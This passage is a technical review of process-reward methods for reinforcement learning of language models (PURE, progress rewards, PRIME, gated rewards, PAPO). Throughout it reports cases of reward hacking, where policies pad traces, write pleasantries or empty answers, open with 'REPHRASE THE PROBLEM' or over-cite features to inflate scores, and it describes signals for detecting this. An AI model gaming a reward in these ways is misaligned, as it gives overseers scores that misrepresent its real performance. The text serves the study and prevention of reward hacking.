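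The process reward adds an average of 0.4 points to greedy accuracy, or about 18 of the 5,000 test problems, and 1.2 points to sampled accuracy. The 28-point rise in the last row looks impressive, but 27 of those points come from the answer reward alone. That model tended to produce strange characters when sampled, and training mostly cured this. (Its 83.3% before training, with one greedy answer per problem, also shows how far models had moved since Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% by choosing among 1,860.)

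All six sampled scores improved, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times if gains and losses were equally likely. The size of the gain is less certain. In a separate test with only the answer reward, Qwen2-1.5B's sampled accuracy varied between 25.8% and 27.1% depending on the number of solutions per question in a batch of fixed size, a range as large as the gain from the PRM.

The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts rose by only 0.1 points on average. The process reward therefore seems to have made the policies more consistent on problems they could already solve. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which supplied the PRM's labels, was weaker at MATH than any of the four mathematics models, so distillation from a stronger model can't explain their gains. On GSM8K, the sampled gains ranged from 0 to 0.8 points.

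### When the process reward did better alone

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a much larger benefit. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, using the λ version of the weighted sum and five traces per problem. A program computes their process reward, so no PRM is needed. It compares the calculations in the trace with those in GSM8K's human-written solution and takes the share of steps that match, less a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

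| Reward | Accuracy | Trace validity | Difference from reference length | Share of steps that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.13% | 0.56 | 3.00 steps | 0.79 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 6.49 steps | 0.64 |
| 0.9 process + 0.1 outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 | 3.49 steps | 0.84 |
| 0.5 process + 0.5 outcome | 57.40% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 process + 0.9 outcome | 49.30% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
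| Outcome only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 3.64 steps | 0.77 |

Process-only training gave the highest accuracy but the lowest trace validity, the share of traces that are logically well formed. Accuracy was measured on all 1,319 test questions and the other three measures on only 45 of them, so process-only training's validity of 0.22 means 10 valid traces. Outcome-only training produced 18, the 0.9 mixture 27 and the untrained model 25. The gap between 10 and 27 is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of questions. The gap between 10 and 18 is just under two standard errors, and the gap between 25 and 27 is too small to indicate a real difference.

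These figures can't be converted into a trace error rate, because the slice is harder than the full test. A third of the slice's questions need six or more steps, compared with 11% of the full test's. The study's CoT-Pass@1 measures only answer accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues' metric of the same name also requires a judge to approve the reasoning.

The process reward already depends partly on the final answer, because GSM8K's reference solutions normally end with the calculation that produces it. In one example problem, the answer is the perimeter of a rectangle 20 feet long and 15 feet wide. Suppose the reference calculates 20 × 2 = 40, 15 × 2 = 30 and 40 + 30 = 70. The outcome reward is 1 for an answer of 70 and 0 for anything else. A three-step trace gets a process reward of 1/3 if only its first calculation matches, 2/3 if only the first two match, and 1 only if it also reaches 70.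 "Process only" is therefore closer to an answer reward with partial credit than to a reward that ignores the answer.

Partial credit is especially useful to a weak policy. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, all five traces in a group will be wrong 59% of the time, and the outcome reward will then give no signal. The process reward can still favour a trace that gets the first two calculations right. It also gives the policy several numbers from a human-written solution, while the outcome reward gives only one. The study doesn't include the natural control of supervised training on those same solutions.

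In the table, process-only training left the share of matching steps at 0.64, lower than for the untrained model. This is puzzling because the process reward measures almost exactly that share. A possible explanation is that the reward divides by the number of steps in the reference instead of the number in the trace, so extra calculations would give more chances to match. This would fit the long traces, in which Palandye and colleagues found duplicated steps and detours. The length penalty evidently didn't prevent these, since it starts only above 7.5 steps for a five-step reference.

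Palandye and colleagues suggest that the 0.1 mixture did worse than either pure reward because its two signals conflict. Under GRPO, however, the outcome reward dominates in groups with both right and wrong answers, so the mixture is almost the same as outcome-only training there. In groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, standardising restores the process reward to full strength, which makes the mixture identical to process-only training. The signals could still conflict between groups, but each condition had only one training run, so the 4.5-point shortfall against outcome-only training may be ordinary variation.

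The same caution applies to the ten-point gap between process-only and outcome-only training, but accuracy rose steadily from the 0.1 mixture to the 0.9 mixture to process-only training, so the gap is less likely to be pure luck. The 30.6-point gain over the untrained model is harder to interpret because that model had to answer without writing any reasoning.

This result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' findings, because the process reward here is a proportion and comes from known intermediate values. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also combines an outcome reward with verified steps, to reduce exploitation of the outcome reward. However, few tasks outside curated mathematics have a reference value for every step, so most hybrid schemes still depend on a learned scorer that the policy can exploit.

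### Signs of exploitation

Four measurements can reveal during training that the policy is exploiting the PRM: the process score compared with accuracy, trace length, policy entropy, and the score from a second PRM.

The most direct sign that a policy is exploiting a process reward model (PRM) is a process score that rises while accuracy stays flat or falls. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems using only PRM scores as the reward. With one PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

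An agent's process reward can rise while its outcomes get worse, even when the outcome still counts toward the reward. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a video-editing agent with a process weight fixed at 0.5. The agent's process reward kept rising while its outcome scores and completion rate fell. They reduced the problem by lowering the weight to zero during training.

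Flat accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison run, because the problems may be too hard. Agrawal and colleagues plotted their rewards on problems selected for difficulty, where the verifier's reward stayed near zero even for GRPO with only an outcome reward. Tiwari and colleagues' small policy would probably have struggled with AIME problems under any reward. Gao and colleagues' result is stronger evidence, because the answer reward alone raised accuracy and adding the PRM lowered it below its starting point.

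Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's traces without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the increase in score came from style. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that this part can't reflect much correct reasoning either.

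Exploitation of the process score can lengthen traces, which is easy to monitor. In Gao and colleagues' runs, both token count and step count rose sharply. But exploitation can also shorten traces. Tiwari and colleagues' second PRM penalised wrong steps, and the policy learned to avoid mistakes by writing no mathematics, only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Word counts can also miss padding. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a policy to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which features of the request mattered, but the training reward checked only whether the features the policy cited were enough to settle the decision. The training reward reached 0.940, while the score based on the exact calculation fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned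 to cite more features, including eight in one example where three settled the decision, but its explanations were unremarkable in length. It helps to count tokens and also anything else the reward could be counting, such as steps, citations or calculations.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69; if they have 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. In Ye and colleagues' weighted-sum baseline, entropy dropped quickly towards zero, and accuracy ended below that of outcome-only GRPO. When entropy is that low, the traces in a group are nearly identical, so GRPO has little to compare. Entropy also falls in successful training as the policy settles on methods that work, so a drop is worrying mainly when accuracy isn't improving.

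Scoring a policy with a second process reward model (PRM) can reveal exploitation of the first that can't be seen in accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues scored two policies with the PRM used in training and with Math-Shepherd's PRM. The policy trained only on PRM scores averaged 0.508 on the training PRM and 0.033 on Math-Shepherd's. The policy trained with their scheme, which uses the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong, averaged 0.201 and 0.142. The two policies received almost the same reward from the verifier, 0.017 and 0.016.

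Scores from different PRMs aren't on the same scale, but the reversal in ranking suggests that the first policy had learned to produce what the training PRM scores highly. The reversal doesn't show that the second policy reasoned well, since over 98% of its answers were wrong. Two PRMs may share a weakness, particularly if they were trained on similar data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement.

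## Step rewards that padding cannot raise

Clip and Delta limit how much a policy can gain from a sum of PRM scores. Other researchers have changed how steps are rewarded. *Stop Summation* values a trace by its worst step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for improving the chance of a right answer. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, score steps with a model that is trained only on final answers and updated as the policy trains. All three use process rewards, but only the PRM in *Stop Summation* was trained on labels of whether each step is valid.

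### Paying for the worst step

Researchers often use the lowest step score to choose among finished traces, and *Stop Summation* applies the same rule in training, in a method called PURE. If step w has the lowest score in a trace of n steps, the credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0 for t > w

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, because the earlier steps helped lead to it, and later steps get nothing. The table shows the sum and the minimum for invented scores.

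| Trace | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps at 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus six filler steps at 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| The same, plus six restatements at 0.95 | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| One polite sentence at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Padding raises the sum of the step rewards in both cases and never raises the minimum. But scoring by the minimum ranks the polite sentence above the sound solution.

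In practice PURE uses a soft version. It multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up as usual:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ ÷ T)

At T = 0.1, the setting used in training, a clearly bad step gets nearly all the weight. When the scores are close together, though, padding still raises the soft minimum a little. For example, a trace with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a soft minimum of 0.85, and ten extra steps at 0.95 would raise it to 0.90.

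*Stop Summation* illustrates the difference with a real trace about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The PRM's scores can be negative, and the last column shows the result of applying T = 0.1 to them.

| Step | PRM score | Sum from this step on | Soft minimum from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.66 |
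| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

Summing the step rewards encourages the planning steps and discourages all the solving steps, so the policy learns to plan and then stop. Taking the minimum discourages every step up to the worst one.

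The paper presents the low-scoring steps as mistakes, but the printed calculation is correct. Rotating √2 − 3√2i by π/4 gives 4 − 2i, and adding back the centre, 2 − 3i, gives 6 − 5i, the answer in the trace. The PRM seems to have scored correct steps too low. When the minimum step score determines the reward, one such error is enough to lower the reward for a whole sound trace.

### PRM scores, a verifier, or both

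The PURE researchers trained their PRM on PRM800K, the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. They used about 8,000 MATH problems to train three policies, each with a different reward: PRM scores alone, a verifier alone, or a mixture of the two. In the mixture, every problem had PRM scores, but only a tenth had an answer for the verifier to check. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

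| Starting model | Before | PRM only | Verifier only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The paper's headline result is the 53.3% average, five points above the verifier alone. AMC23, a 40-problem test on which the mixture solved nine more problems, accounts for 4.5 of those points, and the other four benchmarks together account for 0.5. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is smaller but more convincing, because the mixture led by 4.0 to 5.2 points on each of the three largest benchmarks. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, with one greedy answer per problem. Choosing the best checkpoint favours runs whose scores fluctuate a lot.

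The differences in stability are much larger. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, with or without the verifier, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30%, well below the untrained model's. With the minimum, the PRM-only run improved until about step 270. Then the process score climbed while the verifier's score, which the researchers logged but didn't use, fell sharply. This happened in every PRM-only experiment. The mixture, which included answer checks on a tenth of the problems, avoided it for the whole run, so the minimum alone seems to have delayed exploitation without preventing it.

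### Exploitation that the minimum allows

The PRM-only policies ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. *Stop Summation* attributes this to the PRM's architecture, which processes text from left to right and so scores a pleasantry before it can detect that no solution follows. Using the minimum step score also encourages short outputs, because each further step can lower the score but can't raise it. A policy with no answer check therefore does best by stopping early.

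Another shortcut came from the baseline, the quantity that training subtracts from each reward to get an advantage. The researchers tried subtracting the average step score of the other traces at every step, which took more away from traces with more steps. The policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step for the PRM to score. Subtracting a baseline per token, scaled by the maximum length instead of the trace's own length, removed the incentive to do this.

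Even the mixture collapsed in one run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process rewards doubled. Until step 360, only traces with wrong answers were long and repetitive. At step 361, some traces with correct answers also began to repeat and run into the length limit. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. The run saved checkpoints every 50 steps, so the entire collapse happened between two of them.

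*Stop Summation* calls these traces pseudo-positives, because the verifier rewards them in full despite the repetition. This probably explains only part of the collapse. In the mixture, the verifier gives rewards on only a tenth of the problems, so on the rest any reward for repetition had to come from the PRM, whose training data didn't include this kind of repetition. The researchers also tried withholding the reward for correct answers in highly repetitive traces, but this didn't help much because the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

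### Paying for progress

Setlur and colleagues reject the idea that a process reward should judge whether a step is mathematically correct. They want it to help the policy find right answers, and they argue that a policy may need trivial or even incorrect steps along the way. Their reward depends on a second model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from any point:

progress of a step = prover's chance of success after the step − its chance before the step

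Suppose the prover's chance of success starts at 0.5, then moves to 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0 as the policy writes four steps. The steps receive rewards of +0.1, +0.1, −0.6 and −0.1. They total −0.5, which is the final outcome minus the starting chance, so extra steps can't change the total. A step that restates the problem doesn't change the prover's chance and receives 0.

In training, each step's effective reward is Q + α × progress, where Q is the policy's own chance of success from that step, α is a weight, and progress is the change in the prover's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance itself instead of the change. Under that scheme, a restatement written when the chance is 0.7 earns 0.7. The policy learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and the same thing happened in repeated training runs. In one answer shown in the paper, the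 policy writes this opening and then gives −2 as the value of an expression that equals −12.

The prover's chance of success must differ between good and bad steps. A natural family of provers makes K attempts and keeps a correct one if there is any. If the policy would succeed with probability q after a step, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. For example, if the policy would succeed 30% of the time after one step and 10% after another, the prover's chances are 1 − 0.7ᴷ and 1 − 0.9ᴷ.

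| Attempts, K | After the better step | After the worse step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A prover given 32 attempts succeeds from almost any step, and a very weak prover fails from almost any step, so in both cases the success rate barely depends on which step was taken. Using the policy as its own prover is also a problem, because its progress scores give the same expected update as the outcome reward alone. Nor should a prover rank steps in nearly the opposite order from the policy, because the two signals will conflict. In the team's search experiments, giving the prover four attempts worked better than giving it two or 32.

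The team used reinforcement learning to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. For both sizes, adding progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 points over training with outcome rewards alone, and matched that baseline's accuracy in roughly a sixth of the iterations. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The policies soon overtook it, so copying a stronger prover can't explain the gain. However, the model that predicted progress had 9 billion parameters, more than the smaller policy.

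This result was striking in 2024 because earlier PRMs had added only 1 or 2 points in training. But the efficiency figure leaves out the computation needed to build the reward. The team collected over 300,000 partial solutions for each base policy and estimated the chance of success from each with 20 completions, or about 6 million completions per policy. Training the 2-billion-parameter policy itself took 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 traces.

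Progress rewards can also give credit for false steps. In trace B, two sign errors cancel. If the prover's chance of reaching the right answer is 0.9 after the second line and 0.25 after the first error, that error gets a reward of −0.65. The second error produces the right answer, so the chance rises to 1 and the step gets +0.75, the highest reward in the trace.

### The cost of measuring progress

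*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares step rewards with outcome-only GRPO at equal compute, with hypotheses fixed in advance. The main step reward cuts each trace at five points, samples continuations from each cut, and credits each segment with the change in success rate. The policy being trained writes the continuations, so it is its own prover, which Setlur and colleagues advise against. The study therefore doesn't test their recommended design, but it does show how much compute it takes to measure progress by sampling.

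With four continuations per cut, the continuations took 91% of all generated tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the step reward led GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But when both runs generated the same number of tokens, the step reward finished 14.3 points behind, because it had made 50 updates to GRPO's 584. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. Using one continuation per cut reduced the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time.

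In another experiment with longer traces, Singh and colleagues trained with step rewards for as long as GRPO took to use up its tokens. The version with four continuations still trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. The version with one continuation trailed by 1.1 points, which could be chance.

A trained predictor avoids most of the sampling and is closer to what Setlur and colleagues used. Singh and colleagues tried a simple predictor that estimates the chance of success from the policy's internal activations. At equal tokens, two versions finished within 2 points of GRPO, one of them 0.7 points ahead, but both fell slightly behind when the time spent fitting the predictor was included. The models were small and their traces short, and the predictor again estimated the policy's own chance of success, not a separate prover's. A good separate prover might still be worth the extra compute, but the sixfold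 saving in iterations isn't enough to establish that.

The study also found that a policy can over-optimise a progress-type reward without padding. In separate runs, a high weight on the step reward cut greedy accuracy from 25% to 12%, while responses stayed within 1% of their length in the low-weight runs. Entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, whereas it fell towards zero in Ye and colleagues' weighted-sum runs. Checks for longer responses or falling entropy would therefore not have detected this failure.

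### Step scores learned from final answers

PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, needs neither step labels nor a prover. It trains a second language model, φ, alongside the policy and compares it with a fixed reference model. The score of a token is

r(yₜ) = β log [ π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) ÷ π_ref(yₜ | earlier text) ]

where π is the probability that each model gives the token and β = 0.05. If φ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the token earns 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035. If φ gives it 0.1, it earns −0.055. Adding up the scores gives a score for the whole trace, and training pushes that total up when the final answer is right and down when it is wrong.

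Each round of training has the following steps:

1. The policy writes four traces for each problem, and the verifier checks the answers.
2. A filter keeps problems of medium difficulty.
3. The model φ scores every token, then learns from the same traces and their right-or-wrong labels.
4. The policy learns from the sum of two advantages, one from the verifier and one from the token scores.

Both φ and the reference start as copies of the initial policy, so every token score is 0 at first.

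The formula does not rule out padding. If φ starts to give some filler phrase a high score, the policy can get more reward by repeating it. Updating φ protects against this, because when padded traces end in wrong answers, φ is trained to score them lower. Cui and colleagues tested this by training a PRM in advance on 500,000 extra examples and either freezing it or continuing to update it. The frozen PRM was accurate at first in telling right traces from wrong ones, then got steadily worse as the policy changed. The updated PRM improved, and the policy trained with it did better. A PRM that started as a copy of the policy, with no advance training, did best.

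In the main comparison, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, and outcome-only training averaged 36.9%. Both runs started from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B and lasted 240 steps. The 15.1-point improvement in the paper's abstract compares a longer PRIME run with the starting model, so much of it comes from outcome training. PRIME's gain over outcome-only training was 1.7 points with GRPO, 1.8 with a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE and 3.6 with PPO.

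PRIME's steps also take longer, at 680 seconds against 531 for outcome-only training, so PRIME completes about 187 steps in the time outcome-only training takes for 240. PRIME averaged 36.5% at step 160 and 41.0% at step 240, and linear interpolation gives about 38.0% at step 187. That reduces its lead from four points at equal steps to one at equal time. The comparison on training reward is more favorable to PRIME, which reached the outcome-only run's level in 40% of the steps, or about half the time. PRIME also kept a 3.7-point lead in runs of up to 800 steps, so its gain doesn't seem to come only from faster learning early on. Still, learning speed depends partly on tuning. Singh and colleagues raised outcome-only GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points on one small model just by doubling its learning rate, though the same change hurt another model.

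Distillation can't explain PRIME's gain, because φ starts as a copy of the policy and learns from the same answers. In a further test with a 7-billion-parameter policy, replacing φ with a model of 3 or 14 billion parameters made little difference. PRIME adds a way of spreading the answer's credit over the trace, but the training labels do very little to determine how it is spread. If a trace's total score is 2, the loss is the same whether the credit is spread evenly or sits entirely on the last token. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) makes the related criticism that training fits φ to complete answers, but PRIME uses its scores partway through. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that such token scores fit the training data well but often generalise poorly.

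Trace B would count as a positive example for φ, as it would for an ORM. It is unclear whether step labels would make φ better at rejecting false steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of reward model, found that training on step-level data brought no further improvement, but that test measured how well the model selected correct answers, not how well it rejected false steps.

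## Paying for good reasoning only when the answer is right

A weighted sum can give a policy process reward even when its answer is wrong. A correctness gate prevents this, in its simplest form by multiplying the outcome reward o by the process reward q (R = o × q). Gates are also used outside mathematics, for example in *StructReward* (2026), which applies one to problems that combine text with images.

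### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

Verma's practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes training without a gate. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using a weighted sum of five terms as the reward. One term was F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference, from 0 to 1. Another rewarded answers that the retrieved text supported, and the other three penalized extra searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

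Between steps 500 and 1,000 the training reward climbed to about 0.50, while the share of held-out questions answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that long outputs were being cut off and doubled the length limit, but the collapse came back at step 1,416. The model had learned to look like a careful searcher, because the behaviour terms paid out whether or not the answer was right. Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the problem, and so changed the form of the reward:

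R = F1 + g × (the other four terms), where g = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate g is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. If the other terms add up to 0.5, the plain sum gives a reward of 0.5 for a wrong answer and 1.5 for an exact one, while the gated version gives 0 and 1.37.

Verma prefers this gradual gate to an all-or-nothing one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That probably isn't why it helps, since GRPO never differentiates the reward. Partial credit for near misses is a more plausible benefit. As a side effect, the gate cancels penalties, so a wrong answer after twenty pointless searches gets the same 0 as a wrong answer after one. For long web tasks, Verma recommends keeping penalties for malformed, unsafe or repeated actions outside the gate.

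When Verma later removed the gate from the final design, which also had a separate fix for falling entropy, training gave worse results but did not collapse as it had before. Two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not reconcile them. That gap is larger than the original fall in accuracy, so the account is better evidence for the pattern than for its size.

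### H²R's rule on four traces

In H²R, Tu and colleagues give a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a right answer a reward of 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p ÷ 4), where p is a judge's 1-to-5 rating of the reasoning. The table applies this rule to traces A to D, using invented ratings, and compares it with an ungated sum with the same weights, 0.6 × o + 0.4 × min(1, p ÷ 4).

| Trace | Rating | Gated reward | Advantage | Ungated reward | Advantage |
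|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, sound | 5 | 1.0 | +1.21 | 1.0 | +1.24 |
| B: right, flawed | 2 | 0.8 | +0.77 | 0.8 | +0.69 |
| C: wrong, one slip | 3 | 0 | −0.99 | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| D: wrong from the start | 1 | 0 | −0.99 | 0.1 | −1.24 |

The gate changes little here because both rules rank every right answer above every wrong one. The judge's instructions cap the rating of a wrong answer at 3, so even without the gate a wrong answer earns at most 0.3, while a right answer always earns at least 0.7. The rules differ more when all the answers are wrong. In a group of just C and D, the ungated rule gives C an advantage of +1, which trains the policy to write more traces like C, while the gated rule gives both an advantage of 0.

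Tu and colleagues compared three versions on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The hard gate described above scored 45.65%, a soft gate, which can give wrong answers some reward, scored 41.30%, and no gate scored 39.13%. The test set has only 46 problems, so the three versions solved 21, 19 and 18 of them, and each score has a standard error of about 7 points.

Another experiment by Tu and colleagues gives a rough idea of the noise. They sampled only two traces per problem, and in a group of two, GRPO's standardisation gives the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, however far apart they are. Base rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 all produce the same advantages, so the choice between them shouldn't affect accuracy. Yet when they tried all three, accuracy averaged over three seeds ranged from 42.0% to 45.65%. Unless their code departs from standard GRPO, that 3.6-point range is noise, and the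 hard gate's lead over the soft gate is only 4.35 points.

Groups of two also limit what the ablation tests. If the ungated version kept the same weights, the gate mattered only when both answers were wrong. The result would then mean that ranking two failed proofs by the judge's rating was unhelpful or mildly harmful. It would not show whether fluent wrong answers can outrank right ones.

Tu and colleagues also measure reward exploitation as the share of wrong answers rated 3 or more. They report 34.2% with no gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 0.0% with the hard gate. The last figure doesn't fit their other numbers. If no wrong answer scored above 2, the average rating could be at most 0.4565 × 5 + 0.5435 × 2 = 3.37, even with every right answer at 5, but they report an average of 3.89 over all test answers. Perhaps they counted the process credit left after the gate, which is zero for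 wrong answers by definition. Either way, the 0.0% is not good evidence that the policy stopped writing plausible but invalid proofs.

OpenAI's o3-mini both judged whether each proof was correct and rated its reasoning. Two of the researchers checked 25 of its correctness judgments and agreed with 23. When DeepSeek-R1 rescored answers from a related set of policies, it accepted two or three fewer of the 46 answers under each training condition than o3-mini had, a difference about as large as the gate's effect.

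Much of H²R's gain appears to come from its hints. The policy sees solutions to easier sub-questions of each problem during training, but not at test time. When Tu and colleagues kept the gated reward but attached hints from unrelated problems, results stayed within about one or two test problems of the baseline trained without hints. They did not test useful hints with an outcome-only reward, a comparison that would show what the gated process score adds.

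### Standardising the two signals separately

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence about gates. Its process score comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which reads the problem, a reference solution and the trace. The model gives 0 if the reasoning is fatally flawed, 0.5 if it is mostly correct with omissions or minor errors, and 1 if it is fully correct.

They first used this score as the only reward for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, reached 44.0% by step 300. Responses then kept getting longer, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward approached its maximum. On one number-theory problem, all three sampled responses began sensibly, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and gave the answer to that instead.

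Multiplying the process score by the outcome reward prevented the collapse but hardly improved on outcome-only training, with 46.7% against 46.3%. Tan and colleagues blame the way GRPO standardises the product. In a group with both right and wrong answers, most of the variation in reward is the difference between right and wrong, so differences among right answers count for less. PAPO standardises the signals separately and adds the results:

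A_out = (o − mean of o) ÷ (standard deviation of o), over all traces in the group

A_proc = (q − mean of q) ÷ (standard deviation of q), over the right traces only

A = A_out + A_proc

A_proc is 0 for wrong answers and for every answer in a group with fewer than two right ones. The table shows an example group of eight traces, in which three right traces score 1, one right trace scores 0.5 and four traces are wrong. It also shows a variant that Tan and colleagues tested, in which A_proc is computed over the whole group, with wrong answers counted as 0.

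| Trace | Outcome only | Product, o × q | A_proc over all traces | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, scores 1 | +1.00 | +1.21 | +2.21 | +1.58 |
| Right, scores 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.13 | +1.13 | −0.73 |
| Wrong | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.94 | −1.00 |

Only PAPO discourages the trace that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Multiplying the process and outcome rewards still slightly reinforces it. When A_proc is computed over the whole group, it mostly repeats the distinction between right and wrong answers that A_out already makes.

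In large groups, PAPO's scaling can make training discourage a right answer with a small gap in its reasoning more strongly than a wrong answer. For example, if eight of sixteen traces are right, and seven of those score 1 for reasoning while the eighth scores 0.5, the eighth gets 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while each wrong answer gets −1. This can't happen with the groups of eight that Tan and colleagues normally use.

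These are the results for the four rules on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Rule | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 46.3% | 80.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Product | 46.7% | 80.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| A_proc over all traces | 49.6% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| PAPO | 51.3% | 82.3% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

PAPO's lead over the product on OlympiadBench is 31 problems. Both policies were trained with the same judge, so extra information from a larger model can't explain that lead. Such information could explain part of PAPO's lead over outcome-only training, because the judge has more parameters than the policy and is given a full reference solution. A 120-billion-parameter judge with a finer, five-level scale raised PAPO to 54.7%.

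Tan and colleagues emphasise that PAPO keeps learning when every answer in a group is right. During outcome-only training, the share of traces with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, while with PAPO it stayed at about 44%. This helps explain PAPO's lead over outcome-only training but not its lead over the product. In an all-right group, the product is just q, and standardising it gives exactly PAPO's advantages. Any benefit from separate standardisation must therefore come from groups with both right and wrong answers. PAPO's lead over the product could also be ordinary variation between runs, since the paper gives no spread for the product.

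The main comparison covers five starting models and reports standard deviations over three seeds. Comparing best checkpoints on OlympiadBench, the gains over outcome-only training were 3.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 5.0 for the 7B model, 5.5 for the 14B model, 6.1 for Qwen3-4B and 5.2 for SmolLM3-3B. For the 7B model, the standard deviations were 0.6 and 0.7 points, so the 5-point gain is well outside the variation between seeds. The gap between the 7B policies was 8.3 points at the final step, because outcome-only training had declined from its best checkpoint.

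PAPO also passes a test that most hybrid schemes are never given, in which Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with random scores or with the length of the response and kept the rest of the training the same.

| Process signal | Best OlympiadBench score | Score at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's scores, right traces only (PAPO) | 50.0% | 49.7% |
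| Random, three levels, right traces only | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Random, five levels, right traces only | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length, right traces only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, all traces | 43.1% | 1.7% |

Random scores did harm, as one would expect when standardising turns noise into full-strength advantages. The judge's scores must therefore contain useful information, and human ratings support this. On 332 right answers from the untrained 7B model, the judge gave the same score as the majority of three annotators 94.6% of the time. Giving every trace full marks would have matched the majority about 72% of the time. But Tan and colleagues did this check before training, and a policy that learns from a judge may start producing traces that the judge overrates.

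Separate standardisation doesn't always help. Verma standardised each of the search agent's reward terms over the whole group, and none of four versions beat the gated sum. One crashed and another ran out of memory, so the test was imperfect. Verma's explanation is that the terms were correlated, so their separate advantages partly cancelled. Standardising over whole groups also did worse in Tan and colleagues' ablation.

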